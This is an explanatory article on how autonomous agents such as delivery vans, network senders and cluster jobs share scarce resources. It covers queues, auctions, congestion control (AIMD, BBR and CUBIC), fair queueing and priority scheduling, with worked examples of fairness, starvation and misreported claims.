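# Priority rules for AI agents that share infrastructure without people present

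## What has to be decided when machines share something scarce?

AI agents use priority rules to settle among themselves which of them uses a shared resource first, or takes the larger part of it, when there is not enough for all. An *agent* is a program or machine that decides and acts by itself for a person or organisation, called its *principal*. The resource may be a charging bay, a radio channel, a processor or a stretch of road. Many of the rules are old human ones, such as queues, auctions and giving way to the right, but no person is present to make an exception or notice when a rule produces an absurd result.

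### Three vans and one charger

Suppose three self-driving delivery vans from three companies reach the same public charger shortly before two in the morning. The charger connects to vehicles automatically and has one bay, which comes free at two. A full charge takes three to four hours and all three routes start at six, so only one van can fill its battery in time.

| Van | Arrives | Battery | Day's earnings without a charge | Day's earnings with a charge | Most its company would pay |
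|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery | 01:50 | 20% | €100 | €130 | €30 |
| Pharmacy | 01:53 | 4% | €0 | €60 | €60 |
| Parcel | 01:56 | 25% | €80 | €170 | €90 |

The case is invented but close to reality. *Two Robotaxis Come Into a Bar…* (Herger, 2026) describes a Waymo robotaxi and a test vehicle from Lucid, Nuro and Uber charging side by side at public chargers in Mountain View, California. A safety driver plugged in the test vehicle, but Herger saw nobody near the Waymo. *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz, 2026) simulates vans, about half of which cannot finish a shift on their starting charge.

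The charger's *capacity*, C, is the number of vans it can serve at once, which is one. The number of agents, N, is three. *Overload* is demand above capacity in a given period, so tonight's overload is two vans. Real agents may know none of these figures. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) models agents that decide at every step whether to try for the resource without knowing C or N. Each attempt uses some of the agent's battery power or causes it some wear.

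A *priority* is a claim to go before others, or to get a larger share, when the resource cannot serve everyone. A *protocol* is a shared set of rules for what agents may signal and do, and who then gets the resource. A simple case without a protocol shows why the vans need one. Each van either tries for the bay or stays away. If two or more try at once, they block the entrance until morning, and each failed attempt costs €5. If exactly one van tries, no van can do better by changing only its own choice, because the van in the bay would miss its charge by leaving and either of the others would lose €5 by trying too. Game theorists call such a set of choices a *Nash equilibrium*.

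There are three equilibria of this kind, one for each van, and each company prefers a different one. There are also worse equilibria, including one in which the parcel van stays away, the grocery van tries with probability 12/13 and the pharmacy van tries with probability 6/7. Neither can gain by trying more or less often, yet they block each other on about four nights in five. A protocol is useful, at a minimum, because all three vans can use it to determine in advance which of the better equilibria they are in.

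### Three rules, three winners

Under first come, first served, the grocery van gets the bay. If the neediest van gets it, with need defined as the lowest battery, it goes to the pharmacy van. If the highest bidder gets it, it goes to the parcel van.

The best result depends on the measure used. The three companies together earn €210 if the grocery van charges, €240 if the pharmacy van does and €270 if the parcel van does, so the auction gives the highest *total benefit*. But the worst-off company earns €60 if the pharmacy van charges and nothing otherwise. In their survey *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues call the sum "utilitarian" social welfare and the position of the worst-off agent "egalitarian" social welfare. The egalitarian measure is one way to define *fairness*. Another is equal turns over a month, which could favour a different van tonight.

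First come, first served does poorly on both measures in this example, but it has the advantage of not relying on what the vans report, because the charger can record arrival times itself.

The table also leaves out the patients waiting for the pharmacy van. They are *third parties*, people whom the allocation affects but whom no agent represents in it. If the harm to them from a missed delivery is valued at more than €30, the pharmacy van wins on total benefit too.

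Whichever van gets the bay also keeps the others from using it. This effect on the other vans is an *externality*, and its size depends partly on the protocol. In the battery model of Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz, a van charges at constant power up to 80 per cent and then more and more slowly, so the last twenty points of charge can take as long as the sixty before them. A van that charges fully therefore holds the bay for about twice as long as one that leaves at 80 per cent. If the protocol made every van leave at 80 per cent, any two of the three could charge before six, which would reduce the overload from two vans to one without new hardware, provided that 80 per cent is enough for the day's route.

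### What else a protocol has to get right

Total benefit and fairness are ways to judge the outcome. A protocol also has to keep working when machines follow it exactly, thousands of times.

*Safety* means that no run ends in a collision or an overloaded cable, so a good average is not enough. *Deadlock* means that agents block one another so that none can proceed, and even sensible rules can cause it. If four robots reach a crossing at the same moment and each must give way to the robot on its right, all four will wait forever, because each has a robot on its right. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, warn that naive rules of this sort quickly lead to deadlock.

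*Starvation* means that one agent waits indefinitely because others always go first. If the same three vans meet every night with the same bids, the pharmacy van never charges. Starvation is easier to overlook than deadlock because the charger is busy all night and its usage figures look good, whereas a deadlock leaves the resource idle, which someone will eventually notice.

A priority rule also needs *resistance to false claims*. The 4 per cent figure may come only from the pharmacy van's own report. Once the companies know that the lowest battery wins, each has a reason to have its van report 1 per cent. Chevaleyre and colleagues point out that agents may misreport their preferences, and describe incentives for truthfulness as a main objective of mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for self-interested participants. Sometimes a measurement can replace the report, for instance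 if the charger reads the battery level through the cable. Arrival times are harder to fake, but a company can still send its van at midnight to wait in front of the bay, which breaks no rule but wastes the van's time.

### Flows, slots and paths

The bay is a *slot*, something that only one agent can use at a time, and so is a processor that runs one job at a time. Bandwidth and electric power are *flows*, which a protocol can divide into shares of any size. A *path* runs through space and time, so two robots can use the same warehouse aisle, but not the same spot in it at the same second.

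A priority rule has to decide the order of use for a slot and the size of each share for a flow. A flow can serve everyone at once, though each user may get only a little, so overload tends to show up as delay or loss spread over many users. Johnson gives the example of a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different makers share one wireless channel, and too much traffic can delay or lose a critical alert. A path resembles a chain of slots, except that a robot occupies one place while it waits for the next. The robot behind it then has to wait too, and if the waiting robots form a ring, none of them can move, which is called deadlock.

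Whether a resource is shared as a flow or in slots is partly a choice. Chevaleyre and colleagues treat divisibility as a property of the allocation mechanism, not of the resource itself. For example, negotiators could trade 10,000 litres of orange juice as 200 indivisible lots of 50 litres. A site operator could likewise sell power in fixed blocks.

Real sites often have more than one kind of scarce resource. In *A Grid-Aware Agent-Based Model for Analyzing Electric Vehicle Charging Systems* (2026), each charging column has a fixed number of ports and picks one vehicle at a time to receive power, while a facility-wide cap limits the columns' total power. A vehicle can therefore get a port and still wait for electricity, so the protocol has to allocate power as well as ports.

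### Whose agents they are

If one company owned all three vans, there would be little to negotiate, because it could compare the three routes and send one van to the bay. It would not need a dispatcher to coordinate them. Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz gave every van in a simulated fleet the same trained controller, which uses the van's own battery level, route and remaining time, plus the number of busy connectors that nearby stations broadcast. The vans exchanged no messages. Across twenty cities, the best such controller completed 98.6 per cent of shifts on time, against 73 per cent for vans that drove to the nearest station when their batteries ran low. A planner given complete information about the future achieved 99.5 per cent.

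That result is impressive for so little communication, but it depends on a common owner, or at least a common supplier, putting the same controller in every van. Rivals have no obvious reason to do that. They can still accept a common rule, as human drivers do with the rules of the road. Or they can have no rule for the situation, which can lead to standoffs or overuse. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab facing off in the street. In Johnson's results, more sophisticated language-model agents overloaded a scarce resource more often than a simple baseline did.

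Common ownership does not prevent conflict either. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) traces conflicts among agents to five recurring causes: misaligned goals, competition for resources, partial information, divided authority and bad timing. The paper demonstrates this with two applications on a single power grid, one assigned to cut costs and the other to keep reserves. At the hour studied, the cost agent planned to discharge the same batteries that the reserve agent planned to charge.

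### Where the people are

"No people present" describes the moment of allocation. People write the rules beforehand, and they can look at the results afterwards.

The power-grid demonstration shows how much people can settle in advance. Poudel and colleagues had the two agents bargain directly, go through a mediating agent, or submit proposals to a fixed procedure that computed a weighted average. They limited this procedure to ten rounds and made its last average the default if the agents had not agreed by then. In one trial the agents did not agree because the reserve agent would not switch from charging to discharging. The default that the researchers had chosen then took effect without anyone stepping in.

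Later review can reveal patterns that a single night does not. An operator could see from a charger's log that the pharmacy van had lost out on charging twenty nights in a row, and then change the rule. But review cannot undo a collision, so the protocol has to ensure safety and prevent deadlock from the start, while some questions of fairness can be settled later from the logs.

### Rules for societies of machines

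The idea that people should design such rules deliberately, much as legislators write traffic law, developed in the early 1990s. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered mobile robots and rejected two extremes. One was to have a single programmer control every robot. But robots come and go, and there were plans at Stanford for a building with about a hundred of them, each programmed by a different member of the department. The other was to let everyone program freely and have the robots resolve conflicts as they arose, through a supervisor or by negotiation. But the supervisor might receive more requests than it could handle, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step.

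They call the middle course between these extremes a *social law*, which is a restriction that every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. If all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging any messages, but no programmer may plan a route on the left.

How much a traffic law slows robots down depends on the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz calculated the delay for robots on a square grid with n cells along each side. Their simplest law sends every robot around one fixed, snaking circuit through every cell. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but reaching a neighbouring cell can take on the order of n² steps, or about 10,000 on a 100 by 100 grid. A more elaborate law adds a coarser grid of one-way lanes, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes movement inside each block. It requires robots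 to sense others one cell away. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid then takes roughly t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes at most about three times as long as it would alone. This guarantee assumes fairly few robots, on the order of the square root of n.

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could derive a useful law from a description of the agents and their goals, and proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. Speed matters less here than in route planning, which a robot does constantly, because designers need to find the law only once.

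Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994) uses game theory to analyse how machines interact when their designers have different interests. It works at two levels, the "society of designers" who choose the rules and the artificial society of machines that results. Although the designers cannot dictate what goes into a competitor's machine, they can agree on rules under which it is in each designer's own interest to build a machine that behaves well.

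In one of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's examples, an agent gains by hiding a task. Two delivery agents, A and B, start from the same post office on a loop of road eight units long. Each would have to travel eight units to deliver its own letters. If both declare all their letters, they toss a coin to decide which of them delivers everything, so each expects to travel four units. If A hides a letter for a nearby address, its declared letters would take it only six units to deliver, so it can refuse any deal that sends it around the whole loop. B then delivers all the declared letters, and A travels two units to deliver the hidden one, instead of the four it would expect to travel if it were honest.

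The remedy is to change the permitted deals so that one agent must take all the declared letters, with a weighted coin deciding which agent. If A hides its letter under this rule, it has a 3/8 chance of travelling the full loop and a 5/8 chance of making only the short trip, so it expects to travel (3/8 × 8) + (5/8 × 2) = 4.25 units. It would expect to travel only four if it declared the letter, so it has no reason to lie, even if nobody would catch it.

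The grid laws contain nothing of this kind, since they work only if all the robots comply. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory of social laws had assumed obedience, and that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. The van companies are in that position. First come, first served costs the parcel company €90 on a night like this one, and unless the charger can enforce the queue, the company needs some other reason to respect it.

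## How can agents divide bandwidth or charging power when no one is in charge?

Computers on the Internet share links that nobody allocates, and each sender sets its own transmission rate. For a long time, the links stayed usable because senders voluntarily followed a rule for slowing down, which they adopted after a failure in 1986.

In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, dropped from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the trouble to the senders' own software. Computers send data in small units called *packets*. A router that receives packets faster than it can pass them on stores the excess in a buffer and discards whatever does not fit. The senders waited for an acknowledgement of each packet and resent the packet if none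 came in time. Acknowledgements come late on a crowded link, so the senders resent packets that were only waiting in a buffer. The copies lengthened the queue, which delayed more acknowledgements and led to more copies. In this state, called *congestion collapse*, the link is always busy but delivers very little.

Jacobson and Karels reproduced a mild form of congestion collapse. Four machines each sent a megabyte over a shared link that could carry about 25 kilobytes per second. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were retransmissions. One transfer ran at 8 kilobytes per second, two at 5 and one at 0.5, and the remaining capacity was wasted. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the four transfers together filled the link.

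### Small steps up, large steps down

The central part of the remedy limits how much data a sender may have in transit at once. Each round trip without a loss raises the limit by about one packet, and a loss halves it. Such a rule is called *additive increase, multiplicative decrease*, or AIMD. The sender only needs to detect when an acknowledgement fails to arrive, which on the wired networks of 1988 nearly always meant that a buffer somewhere was full. It does not need to know the capacity C, the number of agents N or anyone else's rate.

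A sender speeds up when nothing is wrong because the network gives no signal that the sender could be using more. If two senders share a link and one finishes, the other discovers the free half only by trying for more. Jacobson and Karels also considered raising the rate by a percentage but rejected it. A network saturates easily and recovers slowly, so a percentage increase would overshoot and make traffic swing wildly.

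Suppose a link has a capacity of 10, and senders A and B start at rates of 2 and 6. Each adds 1 per round, and both halve their rates in the round after the total passes 10.

| Round | A | B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 1 |

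Adding 1 to both rates doesn't change the gap between them, but halving both rates halves it, so the gap falls from 4 to 2 to 1 and keeps shrinking. From round 3 on, the total cycles through 6, 8, 10 and 12. The link can carry only 10, so it runs at 85 per cent of capacity on average.

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, explained the convergence with a graph that has A's rate on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The points where the two rates add up to the capacity form a line sloping down, and the points where they are equal form a diagonal from the origin. The two lines cross at the target, 5 and 5 in the example. An additive increase moves the current point parallel to the diagonal. A multiplicative decrease moves it straight towards the origin, and so closer to the diagonal.

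Other combinations do not lead to equal shares. If both senders subtracted 3 after an overload, they would go from 4 and 8 to 1 and 5, and the gap would stay at 4. If they both raised and lowered their rates by percentages, B would always have three times A's rate. Chiu and Jain proved that when senders receive only a yes-or-no signal and use linear rules, the decrease must be multiplicative and the increase must include an additive part. A purely additive increase reaches equal shares fastest.

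The proof assumes that every sender receives the same signal at the same moment. On a real link, whose packet the router discards is partly luck. If only A had lost a packet in round 2, the rates would have gone from 4 and 8 to 2 and 8, and the gap would have grown. AIMD did much better at preventing collapse than at producing equal shares. In Jacobson and Karels's test, two of the improved transfers got 8 kilobytes per second and two got 4.5. The slower two went to machines with older software that acknowledged packets in batches, which made the senders transmit in bursts and lose more packets.

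### Weights as priorities

Equal shares may not be what the principals want. In the hospital ward described earlier, a ventilator alarm should get more of the wireless channel than a routine software update. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, supplied the mathematics for unequal shares. They studied rules that extend AIMD to whole networks, and showed that the rates settle around the solution of an optimisation problem. For a single link the problem is to

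maximise w_1 log x_1 + … + w_N log x_N, subject to x_1 + … + x_N ≤ C,

where x_i is agent i's rate and w_i is its *weight*. A small extra amount of capacity is worth w_i/x_i per unit to agent i, so it is worth less the more the agent already has. At the best division this figure must be the same for everyone. Otherwise, moving some capacity from an agent with a low figure to one with a high figure would raise the sum. The rates are therefore in proportion to the weights, and because they add up to C,

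x_i = w_i C / (w_1 + … + w_N).

Two agents with weights of 3 and 1 divide a capacity of 10 into 7.5 and 2.5. They can reach this division through AIMD if the first adds 3 per round, the second adds 1, and both receive the same signals.

The common figure, the sum of the weights divided by C, acts as a price per unit of capacity. ICIR's research guide, *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, describes an earlier paper by Kelly in which the network shares resources in proportion to how much users choose to pay.

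A weight is a mild kind of priority that gives an agent a larger share without putting it ahead of the others. Since the logarithm falls without limit as a rate approaches zero, every agent with a positive weight gets something. Because the other agents always get a share too, a weight does not guarantee any particular rate. With 10 units to divide, an alarm with weight 3 gets 7.5 units next to one other agent of weight 1, but only 1 unit next to 27 of them. If the alarm needs 2 units to work, the operator has to reserve them.

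The formula defines *proportional fairness*. The main alternative is *max-min fairness*, which raises the smallest share as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The two give the same result on a single link with equal weights and unlimited demand, but they differ when agents use different amounts of the network. Suppose two links in a row each have a capacity of 10. One long connection crosses both links, and each link also carries one short connection. Max-min fairness gives all three connections a rate of 5. Proportional fairness gives the long connection 3⅓ and each short one 6⅔, because each unit given to the long connection uses capacity on both links.

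According to a Princeton University lecture on congestion control, an allocation with equal weights is proportionally fair if no switch to another feasible allocation would produce total percentage gains greater than the total percentage losses. Equal rates of 5 fail this test because moving to the proportional allocation cuts the long connection's rate by 33 per cent but raises each short connection's rate by 33 per cent. Max-min fairness resembles the egalitarian measure from the charger example because it protects the worst-off connection, even when this greatly reduces the others' rates.

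### Senders that do not slow down

All of this assumes that the senders follow the rule. Suppose B transmits at a constant 8 on the link with a capacity of 10, while A keeps to AIMD. The link overloads as soon as A passes 2, so A climbs to about 2, drops to about 1 and climbs again. B keeps roughly four fifths of the link because only A backs off.

A false weight has much the same effect. Three agents with weights of 1 get 3⅓ units each. If one of them claims a weight of 8, it gets 8 units and the others get 1 each. If all three claim 8, they each get 3⅓ again, but no one can tell from the weights whose need is urgent. An operator can put a price on weight, which turns the problem into strategic bidding, or it can assign the weights itself.

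When every sender is greedy, the capacity a link wastes depends on which packets the senders repeat. In the four-machine test, the old software tried to send 25 per cent more data than the link could carry. Jacobson and Karels note that the link would still have delivered data at its full rate if the senders had repeated only the discarded packets, behaviour they call "anti-social but not self-destructive". The waste came from repeating packets that had already arrived or were on their way.

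Internet senders now follow different rules, which provides a large natural experiment. Many use CUBIC, which descends from the 1988 rule and cuts its window by 30 per cent after a loss. In 2016 Google introduced BBR to avoid the long queues that loss-based rules create. BBR sets its rate from estimates of the narrowest link's bandwidth and the delay on an empty path. But the first version, BBRv1, did not slow down for losses as CUBIC does, so it can resemble sender B when it competes with CUBIC.

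Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, ran ten connections over an emulated link of 100 megabits per second in two-minute tests, with every possible mix of BBRv1 and CUBIC. The BBR connections always took more than their share, especially when they were in the minority. The rates also swung back and forth because of how the two algorithms interact. About every ten seconds, BBR cuts its rate to almost nothing for 200 milliseconds to let the buffer empty, so that it can measure the delay without a queue. CUBIC does not cut its rate at the same time, so its packets can keep the buffer partly full. In one run, BBR overestimated the delay by about 34 per cent. It then kept too much data in transit and pushed CUBIC back until a later measurement, with less CUBIC traffic in the buffer, corrected the estimate.

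Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) found in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* that BBR's advantage over CUBIC shrinks as more connections adopt BBR, which fits the ten-connection results. Operators therefore have less reason to switch as BBR spreads. Mishra, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had argued in *Conjecture* that the Internet would probably reach a Nash equilibrium, with both algorithms in use and no connection able to gain by switching. The mix would depend mainly on buffer size.

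Later versions of BBR respond more to signs of congestion. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, measured how much this helped. Their "relative harm" is the fraction of throughput that existing connections lose when newcomers join, minus the fraction they would lose under equal sharing, so zero means the newcomers took only a fair share. When one BBR connection joined five CUBIC connections on a 25-megabit-per-second link with a small buffer, BBRv1 scored 0.68 and BBRv3 scored 0.09. But on fast links with long delays, BBRv3 did about as much harm as BBRv1. In one of the worst cases for brief transfers, a long CUBIC download took about as long to recover after four short BBRv3 transfers as after four from BBRv1.

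Wi-Fi also makes sharing bandwidth harder because many losses there aren't caused by congestion. In the tests in *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025), BBRv1 often exceeded 7.5 megabits per second while CUBIC stayed below 5. BBRv2 slowed down for losses that didn't require it, and sometimes fell below 2. BBRv3 and CUBIC alternated, with one rising towards 7.5 while the other dropped to 2 or 3. Google had moved all its sites to BBRv3 by 2025, according to Ware and colleagues.

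How much bandwidth a service leaves its competitors depends on more than its congestion algorithm. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024), in *Prudentia*, ran pairs of live services against each other over a controlled link with a single shared queue. On average, the losing service got 72 per cent of its max-min fair share. In the worst case, on a link of 50 megabits per second, the file-sharing service Mega left Microsoft's OneDrive 16 per cent of its fair share. Mega downloads over five BBR connections at once. YouTube also uses BBR, but on a link of 8 megabits per second its competitors averaged 117 per cent of their fair share, probably because its player switches to a lower video quality when bandwidth is short.

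Most of the operators the researchers contacted were surprised by such results. Philip and colleagues note that companies reward engineers for making their own service faster, not for being considerate to competitors' traffic. An agent can therefore crowd out others without anyone intending it.

### Enforcement at the link

Jacobson and Karels saw that senders could prevent overload on their own but could not ensure fair shares, because only the router, where the traffic meets, has enough information to do that. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* assumes that users are selfish and shows that the outcome depends crucially on how the switch serves their packets; with a single queue, the users who send the most packets get the most bandwidth.

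With *fair queueing*, the router keeps a separate queue for each connection and serves the queues in turn. If senders A and B both want more than half of a link with a capacity of 10, each gets 5. If B sends 8 anyway, the extra 3 pile up in B's own queue until the router discards them, so B gains nothing and A still gets 5. The router can also enforce weights by serving one queue three times as often as another. The operator sets these weights, so a sender can't raise its own.

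An ordinary router can divide bandwidth among connections without anyone in charge. *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* (Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel, 2025) uses a commercial router to compare a plain shared queue with managed queues, including FQ-CoDel, which separates connections and discards packets that have waited too long. Two congestion-control algorithms, BBRv3 and CUBIC, shared the Wi-Fi link more fairly under the managed queues, especially FQ-CoDel.

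But if a router divides bandwidth equally among connections, an agent can get more by opening more of them. An agent with five connections gets five sixths of a link that it shares with an agent that has one. Extra connections can also slow competing transfers when all traffic shares a single queue, although their number doesn't reliably predict by how much. When Philip and colleagues replaced Mega with five plain BBR connections, competing CUBIC and NewReno transfers got 80 to 90 per cent of their fair share, compared with 22 to 27 per cent against Mega itself. They suspect the difference comes from Mega's timing. Mega waits for all five pieces of a file to arrive before it requests the next five, which produces bursts that CUBIC and NewReno react too slowly to recover from.

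The usual answer is to divide the link first among owners and then among each owner's connections. An owner who opens four more connections then only splits the same share into smaller pieces. This requires the router to know which connections belong together, and it can still count an owner with several accounts as several owners. On the Internet, it is also unclear how much each owner should get when traffic crosses networks that belong to different companies. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (Brown et al., 2024) shows that fixed weights do not solve this if they ignore how the networks connect. It proposes Recursive Congestion Shares, a scheme that sets weights at each point in the network to fit the commercial arrangements there. A connection's share then no longer depends on which congestion algorithm it uses.

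### From packets to charging power

A transformer that feeds a street or a car park resembles a network link, since its capacity is limited and cars arrive and leave without notice. Under AIMD, each charger raises its power by a small step every few seconds. When the total passes a limit, a meter at the transformer broadcasts a signal, and every charger cuts its power by the same fraction. This requires no data on the number of cars or their batteries. *A Survey of Algorithms for Distributed Charging Control of Electric Vehicles* (2019) recommends AIMD for large systems that users join and leave frequently, and *Distributed, Private, and Derandomized Allocation Algorithm for EV Charging* (2018) develops variants intended to be efficient and private.

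Some details have to change for charging, because an overloaded transformer cannot discard excess load. The limit should be below the level at which equipment overheats, so that AIMD can overshoot safely. Chiu and Jain's original scheme similarly marked packets when queues began to build up, before the network had to drop any. Lost signals also need different handling. An Internet sender slows down when it receives no acknowledgments, but a charger that waits for an overload signal will keep raising its power if the transmitter fails. It is safer to broadcast a regular all-clear signal and have chargers cut back when it stops.

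Halving also wastes capacity here. If the steps up are small, total power drifts between half the limit and the full limit, so the cars use about 75 per cent of what is available. If they cut by only a tenth, they use about 95 per cent, but they converge more slowly. Shrinking a gap between two cars by 90 per cent then takes 22 signals, compared with four under halving. Chiu and Jain describe the same trade-off between responsiveness and smoothness.

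A charger that does not respond to the signal is harder to deal with than a sender that takes too much bandwidth. Either the other cars draw less power to compensate, or a breaker cuts off every car. The closest equivalent to fair queueing is to enforce the rule in the chargers, which the site operator controls, so that a car cannot draw more than its charger allows.

The schemes in the survey use different definitions of fairness. One set of AIMD rules gives every car the same priority at home but gives more power to cars that need more energy at a workplace. Other schemes set priorities by battery level or remaining time. Another, based on Kelly's idea, uses willingness to pay, so the price falls for everyone else when the highest payers finish.

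Departure times make the choice of rule much more important, because a car needs a certain amount of energy by a certain hour, and a fair share that arrives too late is of little use. Suppose three cars plug in at ten in the evening, and the transformer can supply an average of 12 kilowatts. Under the first rule, they share the power equally. Under the second, each car's share is weighted by the energy it still needs divided by the hours it has left.

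| Car | Needs | Leaves | Equal share at first | Weighted share at first | Ready, equal shares | Ready, weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 kWh | 00:00 | 4 kW | 6 kW | Leaves with 8 kWh | 00:00 |
| B | 24 kWh | 06:00 | 4 kW | 3 kW | 02:40 | 03:00 |
| C | 24 kWh | 06:00 | 4 kW | 3 kW | 02:40 | 03:00 |

Equal shares leave car A a third short of the charge it needs, while B and C finish more than three hours early. The weighted rule charges all three cars on time and makes little difference to B and C.

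The weighted rule relies on the departure time, which a charger cannot read through the cable. If B falsely claimed that it was leaving at midnight, its weight would rise from 3 to 12. One remedy is to stop charging at the declared time, so that a driver who declares an early departure but stays until morning risks leaving with a half-empty battery.

Even when every car reports honestly, dividing the power can leave some cars undercharged when taking turns would charge them all in time. Suppose a fourth car, D, arrives at ten with the same needs as A. A and D must each average 6 kilowatts until midnight, which would use all the available power. Under the weighted rule, B and C always get some of it, however often the chargers update the weights, so A and D leave without enough charge. If B and C wait until midnight instead, A and D leave with all the charge they need, and B and C are ready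 by four.

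## Who should be served first in a queue for processors or charging bays?

Cars A and D could charge in time only because B and C waited until midnight. Most methods for choosing the order of turns come from computing, where many jobs compete for processors.

The usual method is to sort jobs into *priority classes*. When a processor becomes free, the *scheduler*, the program that assigns work to machines, takes the next job from the highest class with a job waiting. A scheduler may also use *preemption*, taking a processor away from a running job to serve a more urgent one.

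Google's Borg ranks jobs by priority on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines, as Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues describe in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015). Its main priority bands, from highest to lowest, are monitoring, production, batch and best effort. Production jobs include the services that people use directly, while batch jobs may run for days and can usually be delayed. When a production task needs room, Borg can kill batch tasks and restart them elsewhere later. A task can request a warning to give it time to save its work, and the warning arrived about 80 per cent of the time.

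Production tasks have different priority numbers too, but Borg does not let them preempt one another. Otherwise a task could evict a slightly less important one, which would restart on another machine by evicting a third, and so on. A single arrival could interrupt many services, each of which would need time to restart, just to run one slightly more important task. Borg therefore preempts mainly across large differences in importance.

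### How much waiting does priority move?

Suppose one processor serves urgent and ordinary jobs that arrive at random. Service times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, so most jobs are short and a few are long. Urgent work fills 60 per cent of the processor's capacity and ordinary work 30 per cent. Urgent jobs go first, but they do not interrupt a running job.

A new arrival finds the processor busy with probability 0.9. With exponential service, the running job then needs another minute on average, however long it has already run, so the expected delay from this job is 0.9 minutes. An urgent arrival also waits for the urgent jobs already in line. If the mean urgent wait is W_u, there are on average 0.6 W_u urgent jobs in line, and each takes a minute on average. So W_u = 0.9 + 0.6 W_u, and the mean urgent wait is 2.25 minutes.

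An ordinary job waits for the running job and for everything in line ahead of it, and then for every urgent job that arrives in the meantime:

W_o = 0.9 + 0.6 W_u + 0.3 W_o + 0.6 W_o

This gives a wait of 22.5 minutes. Under first come, first served, everyone would wait 9 minutes. The table shows how the waits change with the amount of work labelled urgent, while total work stays at 90 per cent of capacity.

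| Capacity used by urgent jobs | Capacity used by ordinary jobs | Mean urgent wait | Mean ordinary wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1 min | 10 min |
| 60% | 30% | 2.25 min | 22.5 min |
| 80% | 10% | 4.5 min | 45 min |
| 90% | 0% | 9 min | – |

The average wait over all jobs is 9 minutes in every row, because priority only moves waiting from some jobs to others and does not make the processor faster. In the first row this is worthwhile, since urgent jobs wait eight minutes less than they would in a plain queue and ordinary jobs wait one minute more.

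Preemption, which means interrupting a running job to serve an urgent one, makes little difference here. If interrupted jobs can resume where they stopped, it would cut the urgent wait from 2.25 to 1.5 minutes and raise the ordinary delay from 22.5 to 24 minutes. It matters far more when ordinary jobs are long, because without it an urgent job that arrives just after a six-hour batch job has started could wait nearly six hours.

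### When every job is urgent

The lower rows of the table also show what happens when users relabel their work. If the owners of two thirds of the ordinary jobs mark them urgent, the remaining ordinary jobs wait 45 minutes. The owner of any one of these could cut its wait to about a tenth by falsely marking it urgent too. Once every job is marked urgent, they all wait 9 minutes again and the label has no effect.

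When every agent claims urgency, jobs that aren't urgent wait 9 minutes instead of the 22.5 they would wait under honest labels, so the agents that lie have no reason to regret it. The wait for truly urgent jobs quadruples to 9 minutes. If a minute's delay costs €5 for a truly urgent job and €1 for any other, waiting costs €13.50 per minute of operation with honest labels and €29.70 when everyone claims urgency.

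Borg limits such claims with quotas. Teams buy an allowance of processors, memory and disk at a given priority, typically for months, and Borg rejects a job that exceeds its owner's allowance. High-priority quota costs more, and Google sells no more production quota than a cluster can supply. These limits keep high-priority labels scarce, but the labels may still be inaccurate. Verma and colleagues found that many teams bought more quota than they needed, as insurance against future shortages. Every team has unlimited quota at the lowest priority, but this doesn't guarantee that its jobs will run.

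A quota by priority also limits an agent that floods the queue with jobs instead of exaggerating the urgency of one. An agent could get around a quota by number of jobs by submitting a few enormous ones. Auctions, which put a price on each claim, have their own problems.

### Ageing and leases

Ordinary jobs in the 60–30 example wait a long time, but they all get served. A small increase in urgent work can make their wait much longer. If urgent work fills 69 per cent of capacity instead of 60, the mean urgent wait rises from 2.25 to 3.2 minutes, which may go unnoticed, but the mean ordinary wait rises from 22.5 minutes to more than five hours. If urgent work alone fills the processor, ordinary jobs starve, meaning they wait indefinitely. Silberschatz, Galvin and Gagne repeat a rumour in *Operating System Concepts* that when MIT shut down its IBM 7094 in 1973, staff found a low-priority job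 from 1967 that had never run.

The standard way to keep ordinary jobs from waiting indefinitely behind urgent ones is *ageing*, which raises a job's priority as it waits. Suppose an urgent job starts with 30 points, an ordinary job starts with none, and both gain one point per minute. The urgent job can then overtake the ordinary one only if it arrives less than 30 minutes later. A larger head start gets urgent jobs served sooner but can make ordinary jobs wait longer.

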